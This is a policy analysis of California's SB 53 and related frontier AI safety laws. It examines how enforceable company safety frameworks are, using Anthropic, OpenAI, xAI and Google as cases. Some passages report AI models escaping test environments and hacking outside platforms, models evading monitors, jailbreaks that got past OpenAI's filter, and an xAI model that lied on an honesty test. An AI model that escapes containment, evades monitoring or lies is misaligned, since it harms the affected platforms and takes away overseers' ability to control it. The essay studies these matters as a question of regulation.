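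Stanford Law School's essay makes a similar complaint about testing. SB 53 doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or prohibit developers from releasing models that fail their own tests. Companies have to describe what they are doing, but they don't have to prove that it works. The essay also scores the law 1.75 out of 5 against a set of principles for AI oversight. That score is weak evidence about frameworks, since the lowest of its four component scores is for the law's failure to address training data.

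ARI overstates its case when it says that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from announcing that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. Such an announcement probably wouldn't count as a framework under the statute's definition, and hardly any company would publish one. But adding a paragraph about a committee might be enough to meet the definition, and many companies would publish that version, so ARI is probably close to right about it.

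The Attorney General can still enforce some duties against a company whose framework promises nothing, but none of them requires a safeguard. The company may not mislead the public about its risks, and it must report serious incidents. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessments of the risk from its own use of its models. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the company can replace this timetable with "another reasonable schedule" of its own.

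The criticism fits California and Illinois much better than Europe. The EU code of practice requires signatories to describe the mitigations they would need at each risk tier, and the AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risks regardless of what they commit to in their frameworks. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 essay for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher writes that the code imposes "similar obligations" to the state laws, which is too broad given these requirements.

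### What a company can still breach

The best reply to the critics is that a framework can contain enforceable promises without specifying any safeguards. Besides substantive promises about safeguards or the level of risk, such as "we will filter every answer for biological weapons content", a company can make procedural promises about the steps it will take before it decides, such as running an assessment or getting a named person's approval. It can break these procedural promises even if it has made no substantive ones.

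SB 53 pushes companies towards procedural promises. Several of the ten matters that a framework must cover are procedures, including the review of test results and mitigations before deployment. A company can describe that review loosely, but it is hard to describe it without promising to carry out some kind of review.

The promises in this table are invented.

| Promise | What would break it | What the company could still do |
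|---|---|---|
| "We will test each new model for biological weapons risk before release." | Releasing a model before testing it | Use a weak test, or disregard a bad result |
| "The safety committee must approve every Tier 3 release in writing." | Releasing a Tier 3 model without written approval | Approve a model that has no safeguards |
| "We will repeat the tests every six months." | Missing a date | Repeat a test that is out of date |
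| "We will seek outside advice where useful." | Almost nothing | Decide that advice would not be useful |

The first three promises are easier to enforce than many substantive ones, because a missing signature is easy to verify, while experts could disagree at length about whether a filter "reliably" stops a determined attacker. So a framework without binding mitigations still leaves something to enforce.

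Procedures can also make other parts of the law more effective. If a company never tests its model, its executives may honestly believe that the model is safe and say so. Once they have read a test report showing that it isn't, the same statement could violate SB 53's ban on misleading the public, because the company would struggle to show that it spoke in good faith. A committee member who must sign an approval may also hesitate, knowing that an investigator could read it.

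The weakness of procedural promises is familiar from environmental law. The Stanford essay remarks that environmental impact statements "have not halted ecological degradation". In the United States, a federal agency generally has to study a major project's effects before approving it, but it may approve the project even if the study finds harm. Courts can at least hold up the project until the agency has done the study properly. Under SB 53, the penalty for breaking a framework is a fine, so a developer that skipped a test might pay it and keep its model on the market.

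Companies are also free to omit procedures or make them as vague as the promise of outside advice. A company that wants to avoid committing to specific safeguards may well want to avoid committing to specific test dates too, and most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues studied had not committed to a regular testing schedule.

Procedural promises therefore answer only part of the criticism. They give the Attorney General a way to catch a company that skips the tests or meetings it promised. But ARI worries most about a company that runs every test and holds every meeting, learns that its model is dangerous and releases it without safeguards anyway. If the framework contains only procedures, that company has complied with it.

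### Author, judge and editor

Gallagher's main objection is that a company writes its own standard, decides whether it has met it, and can change it if the answer is inconvenient. The essay describes cases in which the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, believes that companies read their rules narrowly, ignored them or rewrote them. Gallagher notes that in a dispute over what one sentence of OpenAI's framework required, no independent body could settle the question before the model's release.

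The reasons given are mostly economic. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer depends on investors and suppliers of computing power, who won't tolerate promises that cut deeply into returns. Even a company founded out of concern for safety then has to behave much like any other. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that a company's rivals can spend less on safety than it does, so when one lab lowers its standards, the others have a reason to follow.

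SB 53 does little to stop a company from changing its framework under this pressure. The law sets no waiting period, so even if the old framework applies until the company publishes a new one, the company could publish it and release the model on the same day.

The main reply is that the company makes the first judgement about what its framework means, but now the Attorney General can disagree and a court can decide. A later edit also doesn't undo an earlier breach. If a company released a model in March that its framework prohibited, it would be just as liable for that release after rewriting the framework in April. ARI complains, correctly, that a company can drop a commitment "simply by publishing an updated policy". Under a purely voluntary policy, though, it could do so without publishing anything.

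A careful drafter can weaken this reply by writing the company's judgement into the rule. If the company promises to limit access to "any model that our safety committee places in Tier 3", rather than "any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon", a court mostly has to consider what the committee decided instead of what the model could do. If the committee honestly but wrongly put the model in Tier 2, the company has still complied.

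Gallagher relies heavily on Holden Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models were below the thresholds in its old policy. Defenders of flexible frameworks use the same account to argue against hard triggers. It probably supports both sides to some degree. The pressure arose because reaching the trigger had very burdensome consequences and the company judged for itself whether it had reached it. A reformer could change either the trigger or who makes that judgment. Karnofsky's experience isn't evidence of which change would be better, since Anthropic tried only changing the trigger.

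The essay's prediction that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules" goes further than the evidence. Zhu found that Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened in their 2026 revisions. The companies have had legal duties in California for less than a year, which leaves little time for convergence to appear. Gallagher's cases do show that a company's good reputation is a poor substitute for an outside check.

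### Auditing a document with little in it

An obvious remedy is an audit. ARI lists verification first among the things SB 53 lacks. Without it, ARI expects the state to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and to act only in "fairly egregious cases".

Gallagher agrees that companies shouldn't grade themselves but doubts that audits alone would help much. She argues that an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53 would probably say yes, because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to comply with. In financial auditing, by comparison, a company doesn't write the accounting rules its auditor applies.

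Auditing companies against promises they wrote themselves could even make the safer company look worse. One company might promise 200 hours of outside attempts to break its filter and stop after 190, while another promises only to classify its model and does so. An accurate audit would find that the first company had broken its framework and the second had followed it fully. A customer who saw only those findings might choose the second company's model, even though that company had not tried to protect it.

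This problem is less severe if the auditor must report facts as well as a verdict. A finding that "the company placed the model in Tier 3, its framework required no safeguards at that tier, and it applied none" would be alarming, even though the company had complied. An auditor with access to internal records could also catch procedural breaches that outsiders can't see, such as a missing approval or a test dated after the release.

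Illinois's auditors will also have to check that a framework covers what the statute requires, but the statute sets no minimum level of safety. A framework could address all ten matters in vague language and pass the audit, unless the auditor took a strict view of what it means to describe an approach.

California does not yet require AI developers to be audited. One new law sets up a voluntary scheme for state-approved verifiers and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither law requires a developer to hire one (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the verifiers can judge whether a model goes "above and beyond minimum compliance requirements". Such an audit would answer Gallagher's objection, because the verifier would not be limited to the company's own promises.

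### Reassurance and the next law

The critics' broadest worry is that a weak law can be worse than no law if it makes people think the problem is under control. According to Stanford Law School's essay, rules like SB 53's could not have stopped the Chernobyl disaster and would only have given "an appearance of regulatory oversight". Reason Foundation supports SB 53 but also warns that reporting could become "a mere administrative formality", with companies filing summaries that nobody uses.

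ARI quotes a similar warning from the expert report that inspired SB 53: "transparency alone is insufficient". The report illustrates this with the tobacco industry's success in distorting public understanding of smoking. A company with a thin framework could likewise advertise, truthfully, that it complies with the nation's leading AI safety law.

It is hard to find evidence that the law has reassured many people. The Stanford essay offers none, and ARI quotes Governor Newsom himself as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

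The claim that weaker laws displace stronger ones is easier to test, and New York provides the best evidence for it. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins suggested that SB 53 might help supporters of New York's stricter RAISE Act, who could now argue that their state should at least match California. A month later, ARI called the RAISE Act the better template because it prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Hochul and the bill's sponsor then rewrote it around California's text and removed the prohibition.

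Still, Governor Hochul had threatened to veto New York's original bill, so without the changes the state might have ended up with no law. SB 53 didn't displace California's own SB 1047, which failed a year before SB 53 existed. Illinois copied most of California's law and added audits, and New York's final text requires more detail than California's.

California's thin law has not stopped its politicians from wanting a stronger one. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations that it set baseline standards for AI companies, instead of leaving this to the companies, and make independent oversight mandatory, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes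 governor in January, promised to move quickly on legislation. These are still proposals, but they come from the governor who signed SB 53 and his successor.

This supports the view of Ziosi, Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They call the law a "critical first step" that should produce evidence for later policy, and write that it should not be "the final chapter". They also treat the question of how detailed frameworks should be as one that California still has to settle. (Singer was a lead writer of the earlier expert report too, so he is partly assessing his own idea.)

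But the law deserves only limited credit for the change of mood. California was reconsidering it partly because of an incident that the law had not required anyone to report. The governor's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state said that the best-known of these, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

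The danger of displacement is greatest in Congress. ARI points out that California passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can correct a weak law fairly easily, while updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree that it needs to change. If Congress adopted SB 53's approach and barred states from going further, California could no longer act on recommendations like those of November. The White House's March 2026 proposals would give developers even more freedom because, as Gallagher notes, they would override state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks.

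## Whether companies promise less when their promises become legally binding

A company has a reason to promise less in a framework that it will be legally bound to follow. Anthropic is the best test of whether this happens, because for nearly ten weeks in the winter of 2025–26 it had both a detailed voluntary policy and a separate framework for California's SB 53.

### What Anthropic had promised voluntarily

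Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), or RSP, was in force that winter. It set two thresholds for weapons and two for automated AI research, each with "Required Safeguards".

A model reached the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured this help against what the same people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. A model needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) if it reached the threshold or if Anthropic couldn't show that it was safely below it.

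For deployment, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required several layers of defence, ongoing monitoring, and red-teaming to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. For security, Anthropic had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not against government hackers who specifically targeted the company. Anthropic expected the security work to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its staff.

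If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees it, to approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the security standard.

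This was close to a binding mitigation, but the same two people decided whether the safeguards met the standard, and a footnote left open how long the red-teaming had to last and what counted as passing. Anthropic promised less for more capable models. It expected models that could substantially help a government's weapons programme to need ASL-4 protections, but it hadn't yet worked out what those were and promised only to define them before training or deploying such a model.

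The policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, had become broader. According to GovAI, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, extended it to any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

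### A separate document for California

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it cited its RSP and said that covered models would be "legally held to this standard". But to comply with the law, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), on 19 December. It was the first major AI company to set out its plans for the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the FCF would serve for SB 53 and "other regulatory requirements", while the RSP would remain a voluntary account of best practice.

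Gallagher, a critic writing for the Midas Project, calls the FCF "significantly thinner" than the RSP and says that it defines risk tiers without attaching binding mitigations. Anthropic's own summary is compatible with this reading but doesn't confirm it. According to the summary, the FCF has a tiered system for evaluating models and "explains our approach to mitigations", which echoes the word "approaches" in SB 53. A company could explain its approach by naming safeguards or by describing a committee that will choose them.

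The table compares the two documents on two risks, using Anthropic's and Gallagher's descriptions for the FCF.

| | RSP version 2.2 (voluntary) | FCF (legally binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons: thresholds | Two, defined by whom the model could help | Tiers |
| Weapons: safeguards | ASL-3 at the lower threshold, with a fallback if late; ASL-4 expected at the upper one, but undefined | An "approach to mitigations" (Anthropic); nothing binding (Gallagher) |
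| Cyberattacks: thresholds | None, only "ongoing assessment" | Tiers |
| Cyberattacks: safeguards | Anthropic would consider restricting access | An "approach to mitigations" (Anthropic); nothing binding (Gallagher) |

If Gallagher is right, Anthropic promised less about weapons in the legally binding FCF than in the voluntary RSP. But it had promised hardly anything about cyberattacks in the RSP, which committed it to testing models before or after release, consulting experts and considering limits on access. The FCF includes cyberattacks in its tier system, so it covers more dangers than the RSP did, even if it requires less once a model turns out to be dangerous.

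Anthropic seems to have widened the FCF since. In July 2026, shortly before the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin, Anthropic described the FCF as also covering harmful manipulation. With that addition, it covers all four risks that every signatory of the EU code of practice must address. Anthropic signed the code, so if it also relies on the FCF in Europe, it has to describe the mitigations it would need at each tier. The current FCF may therefore be more specific than the one Gallagher criticised, or the AI Office may have a fuller version than the public does.

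Gallagher also contrasts the FCF with the "not legally binding" RSP. This contrast is mostly right but slightly overstated, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers the RSP. The Attorney General could sue if Anthropic wrote in the RSP that it was running a filter when it wasn't. Breaking a promise about the future wouldn't necessarily violate the ban, because the company may have made the promise sincerely.

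The Attorney General might also argue that the RSP is itself a "frontier AI framework", since it contains protocols for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) would make this harder to argue. It explains that "catastrophic risk" in the RSP means the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence, and that Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in separate documents.

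### What the February 2026 rewrite kept

Anthropic had presented the RSP as a public promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It split the old commitments into those Anthropic would carry out whatever its rivals did and those it recommended to the whole industry but would not promise to follow alone. The table uses the wording of version 3.4, which has the same structure.

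| If AI could... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against government hackers |
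| sabotage the high-stakes work it is trusted with | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI won't make a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| automate AI research | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, better red-teaming and outside review of its reports | A strong argument covering government-backed attackers, the company's own insiders and the AI itself |

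The plan for known weapons is fairly concrete. It includes filters at least as robust as the first ones Anthropic used for ASL-3, controls on who gets exemptions, and rewards for people who find jailbreaks. An auditor with access could try the same attacks on the old and new filters, which is a clearer test than whether attackers are "highly unlikely" to succeed. The rewrite made the RSP easier to check in this one respect, but Anthropic is promising to keep protections it already has. For more dangerous models, the company's own plan consists largely of research, monitoring and reporting.

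The rewrite also raised a capability threshold. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the job of one of its entry-level remote researchers. This was a written argument that the company had reduced the risk from the model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one, based on a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

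Anthropic still has a duty to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the new automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will hold back until it matches them. Neither rule covers what is probably the most likely situation, where there are several close rivals and some are more careful than others. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

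In exchange, Anthropic took on new reporting duties. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If it concludes that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead largely because its own contribution is small, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects board members.

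Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who assessed the rewrite for GovAI, were "rather negative" at first but later came to view it more favorably. They think dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A real pause would have shown the world that the company considered the danger serious, and a report explaining why it was going ahead won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. They think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before deploying models above a certain level.

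On the other side, they point out that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard it already had, and that no other company explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had left the promise in place and then used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small, even if it wasn't. They conclude that being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise the company won't fulfil.

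Competition is a good defence of dropping the pause, but a weaker one of the change to the affirmative case. Whatever its competitors do, a company can write down why it thinks its own model is safe. Competition would explain that change only if Anthropic thought it might be unable to make the case honestly and would want to go ahead anyway.

Revisions since then have been smaller and mixed. In April the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic committed to disclosing when it redacts part of a report, but it also cut the number of employees entitled to a completely unredacted copy from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The July version also clarified that a model wouldn't cross the automated research threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors kept overall progress at its usual pace.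 None of these revisions restored the pause or the affirmative case.

### What other developers did

OpenAI also has a separate legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it published in May 2026 to sit alongside its older Preparedness Framework. Having a separate document doesn't by itself show that OpenAI promised less. SB 53 had already been in force for four months, so OpenAI presumably relied on the Preparedness Framework to comply at first. A company may also want one document that explains to regulators in California and Europe how its existing practices meet their different rules.

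By Zhu's count, Google DeepMind and Meta promised more in their 2026 revisions, which came after SB 53 took effect, while Anthropic promised less. This suggests that legal force alone does not make companies promise less.

The results look less encouraging without Anthropic. In Zhu's totals, the other five companies weakened, removed or moved 61 commitments and strengthened 41. Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more than they weakened, removed or moved, so Microsoft, Naver and xAI must together have a net loss of more than 20. But Zhu groups commitments that a company moved to another document with those it weakened or removed. A company that moved a promise from its main framework to a legally binding one would therefore appear to have retreated.

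The six companies also added many new commitments, which isn't surprising, since the laws list subjects that a framework has to cover.

xAI shows another way for a company to limit its exposure. Its first draft, from February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher. A fuller version followed in August, while SB 53 was before the legislature, and it contained numbers of a kind that most companies avoid. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records two of them. xAI's models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie.

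So the prospect of a law didn't stop xAI from making promises that outsiders could check. But a model that lied 49 percent of the time would satisfy the second one. A company that fears lawsuits doesn't have to be vague, because it can also promise something precise and easy. (Gallagher disputes whether xAI met even this standard with one of its releases.)

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

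If a company promises less in a legal document than in a voluntary one, the public's loss depends on whether the company would have kept the voluntary promise. The most systematic evidence on whether companies keep voluntary promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored sixteen AI companies on eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, using what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

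These scores probably understate what the companies did, especially on security, where a company may have good reasons to keep quiet. A zero means the public had no evidence that the company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Still, a voluntary promise that nobody can check is worth less than it appears. A shorter list of promises that an Attorney General can investigate might be worth more, provided it includes some safeguards.

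Anthropic followed its own policy better than those averages might suggest. It activated the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, as the policy required, although it wasn't certain that its model had crossed the threshold. In October 2024, it had published a list of its shortfalls during the policy's first year. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some evaluations had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It had also replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, although the policy may have required an update. Anthropic judged that all these shortfalls posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

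Under a voluntary policy, a company can admit such lapses with little consequence. Under SB 53, finishing an evaluation three days after a date promised in the framework could be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The Attorney General would be unlikely to sue over three days, but a lawyer who read Anthropic's list would still have good reason to keep deadlines and test methods out of the binding document, even if the company intended to stick to them.

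### Law, competition and experience

Legal caution best explains the difference between the FCF and the RSP. Anthropic left the RSP's required safeguards for weapons out of the FCF, though it could have copied them over. It did need to write something new for SB 53, because the law defines catastrophe differently and covers subjects that the RSP barely covered, such as cyberattacks, but neither reason explains the omission.

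Timing may explain part of the difference. The rewritten RSP came out only two months after the FCF, so Anthropic was probably already planning to drop some of its promises and would have been foolish to give them legal force first. Timing wouldn't explain leaving out the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic kept in the rewrite and says it achieved at reasonable cost. If the FCF doesn't require them, the most likely reason is fear of liability.

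The rewrite of the RSP is much harder to blame on the law. By then Anthropic's framework under SB 53 was the FCF, so the company could have kept the RSP's promise to pause without much legal risk. It had also been loosening the RSP since long before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. In October 2024 it replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 controls with broader standards and extended the time between some evaluations from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to design the tests for each safety level while still at the level below. That May it expanded the kinds of insiders whose thefts its security did not have to prevent.

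Anthropic's main explanation is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The argument is plausible, but every competitor can use it too, and Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". SB 53 does little to reduce this competitive pressure, because it holds each company to its own document rather than to a common standard. The EU code does more, because some of its requirements apply to every signatory.

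Experience also played a part. Anthropic says its thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it had expected, and it cites a RAND report which found that the highest level of security, which is meant to stop the most capable governments, is "currently not possible". These are good reasons to rewrite promises about future models, but they don't require a company to replace those promises with reports.

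Anthropic says it could have defined the RSP's higher safety levels so that they were easy to comply with, but chose not to because that would have undermined the policy's spirit. If Gallagher is right about the FCF, Anthropic did something similar to what it had rejected when it wrote that document, which the state can enforce.

The laws may also have served as a model for Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and says it borrowed this strategy from the transparency approach it had been promoting for legislation. GovAI notes that Anthropic's new Risk Reports contain much the same information as the reports companies must send to regulators in California and the EU. Lawmakers had taken the idea of a safety framework from companies such as Anthropic, whose policy at the time combined disclosure with required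 safeguards. California adopted mainly the disclosure, and Anthropic has since moved its own policy in the same direction.

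## Whether a regulator can prove that a framework was broken

To win a penalty for a broken framework, California's Attorney General would have to prove which document was the company's framework at the time, what it required, and that the company didn't follow it. The state wouldn't have to prove that anyone was hurt or, on the face of SB 53, that the company violated its framework on purpose. The law excuses a false statement made reasonably and in good faith, but the text in AGORA has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A company that sincerely misread its own framework could therefore still owe a penalty, though probably a smaller one, since the amount depends on severity.

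Evidence may be harder to get. Ziosi and colleagues describe the idea behind the law as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check what they claim. But SB 53 gives the state few ways to check. It provides for summaries, incident reports and tips from staff, but not for inspections. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under other California law, but needs a reason to start looking, which in the best-known dispute so far came from the company's own report.

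### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long tasks by itself. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity, which it had never done for a release before. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses that rating only for models that remove bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

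OpenAI wasn't certain that the model could do this, but gave it a High rating as a precaution. The model was the first to pass all three of the company's tests, which involved hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing them "necessary but not sufficient" for the rating.

Under OpenAI's framework, a High rating for cybersecurity requires, among other things, "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" when the company deploys the model internally on a large scale. These protect against a model that works against its developer, for example by evading its monitors. The clause covers internal use, so the public release did not itself trigger it.

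OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but not in real time. It conceded that the monitoring couldn't prevent harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company has to justify its safeguards.

The company added that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that a High rating always required these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

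The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. It said that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

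OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said that proxy tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy.

### Two readings of the same clause

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework lists the safeguards in a table, next to a description of the risks they address. According to that description, the danger that a model will escape OpenAI's controls arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the safeguards are meant to address that danger, a model without that autonomy doesn't need them.

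But OpenAI put the condition in the description of the risk, not in the requirement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis written before the dispute, gives much the same reading of the clause as the critics, but qualifies it with "probably".

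An appendix to the framework also supports the critics. It lists ways for OpenAI to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough, including showing that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. If a lack of autonomy meant that no safeguards were required, OpenAI would have had little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement.

The choice of reading matters mainly because nobody had a good test for long-range autonomy. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked this autonomy or that other safeguards were adequate. The Attorney General could cite the system card, where OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests and that its monitoring fell short. On OpenAI's reading, the Attorney General would have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, with no better tests than OpenAI's.

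The system card contains one hint of long-range autonomy. US government testers found that the model was still making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. But this doesn't establish long-range autonomy as the framework defines it, which is the ability to carry out something like a full cyberattack without human direction, including tricking people when necessary.

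The state would also have to show that OpenAI's internal use was "large-scale". OpenAI described its monitoring system with the same phrase, and said the system covered all internal use of Codex through standard tools. That would help the state, but the best evidence would be OpenAI's own records of who used the model and for what.

### Whether vagueness protected OpenAI

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It appears to have taken no public action by early December 2026. That doesn't show that the ambiguity protected OpenAI from enforcement, because the office might still be investigating or might have thought the case too minor to be its first.

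The ambiguity gave OpenAI a reasonable defense, though it is unclear whether a court would accept it. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would count against a company's reading of its own framework. But a framework isn't a contract, and courts are also reluctant to punish someone under a rule that didn't clearly prohibit what they did. Even if OpenAI lost, it could argue that an honest misreading deserved a small penalty.

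OpenAI wouldn't have needed this defence under a tiers-only framework, because it would have promised only to rate the model, which it did. The Midas Project could make its allegation only because OpenAI had tied the rating to a particular kind of safeguard. Without that link, critics could have disputed the rating or accused the company of misleading the public, but the second claim would have been weak because OpenAI disclosed the limits of its monitoring.

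The same release also shows how little a regulator can do to enforce a promise that depends on the company's judgement. The framework required protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm from misuse. One protection was an automated reviewer that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past it and found six jailbreaks that worked on every example they were given. The UK government's AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours of manual work to develop a jailbreak that succeeded on 78 percent of a set of prohibited requests, with up to 200 attempts at each.

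OpenAI decided that the testers' jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release, because it had other defences, such as restricting suspicious accounts, and would fix the weaknesses. That may have been reasonable, but the framework leaves the decision to an internal advisory group and the company's leaders. If they considered the evidence and decided the protections were sufficient, the Attorney General would have to argue that no honest reading of the evidence could support their decision. The Midas Project's allegation, by contrast, concerned monitoring that OpenAI itself had called inadequate for this purpose.

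### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A numerical limit would seem to avoid such arguments. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test.

xAI's answer was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control may be greater for such models, since they often act on a user's behalf. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 percent, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but it must be the rate of lying, or the model would have failed.)

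SB 53 could not have applied to Grok Code Fast 1, because Governor Newsom hadn't yet signed it. If a company did the same today, the Attorney General would have a much simpler case than the one against OpenAI. The limit and the release date would be public, and so would the score if the company published it. Nobody would need to assess the company's safeguards or decide what rate of lying is acceptable.

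The company could still argue about which models the limit covered. The Attorney General would check whether the framework made an exception for coding models, and if it didn't, the company's explanation would look like an excuse. But the company might have a better defence under SB 53, which requires a framework only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small, fast coding model might fall below that threshold, and an outsider may have no way of knowing how much computation was used to train it.

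### Google's Deep Think

Only Google has the facts needed to settle a dispute over its models. On 12 February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning about a problem. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

Gallagher reports that the updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. This looks like a material increase, although the previous version of Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison. The test is also weak evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

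When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

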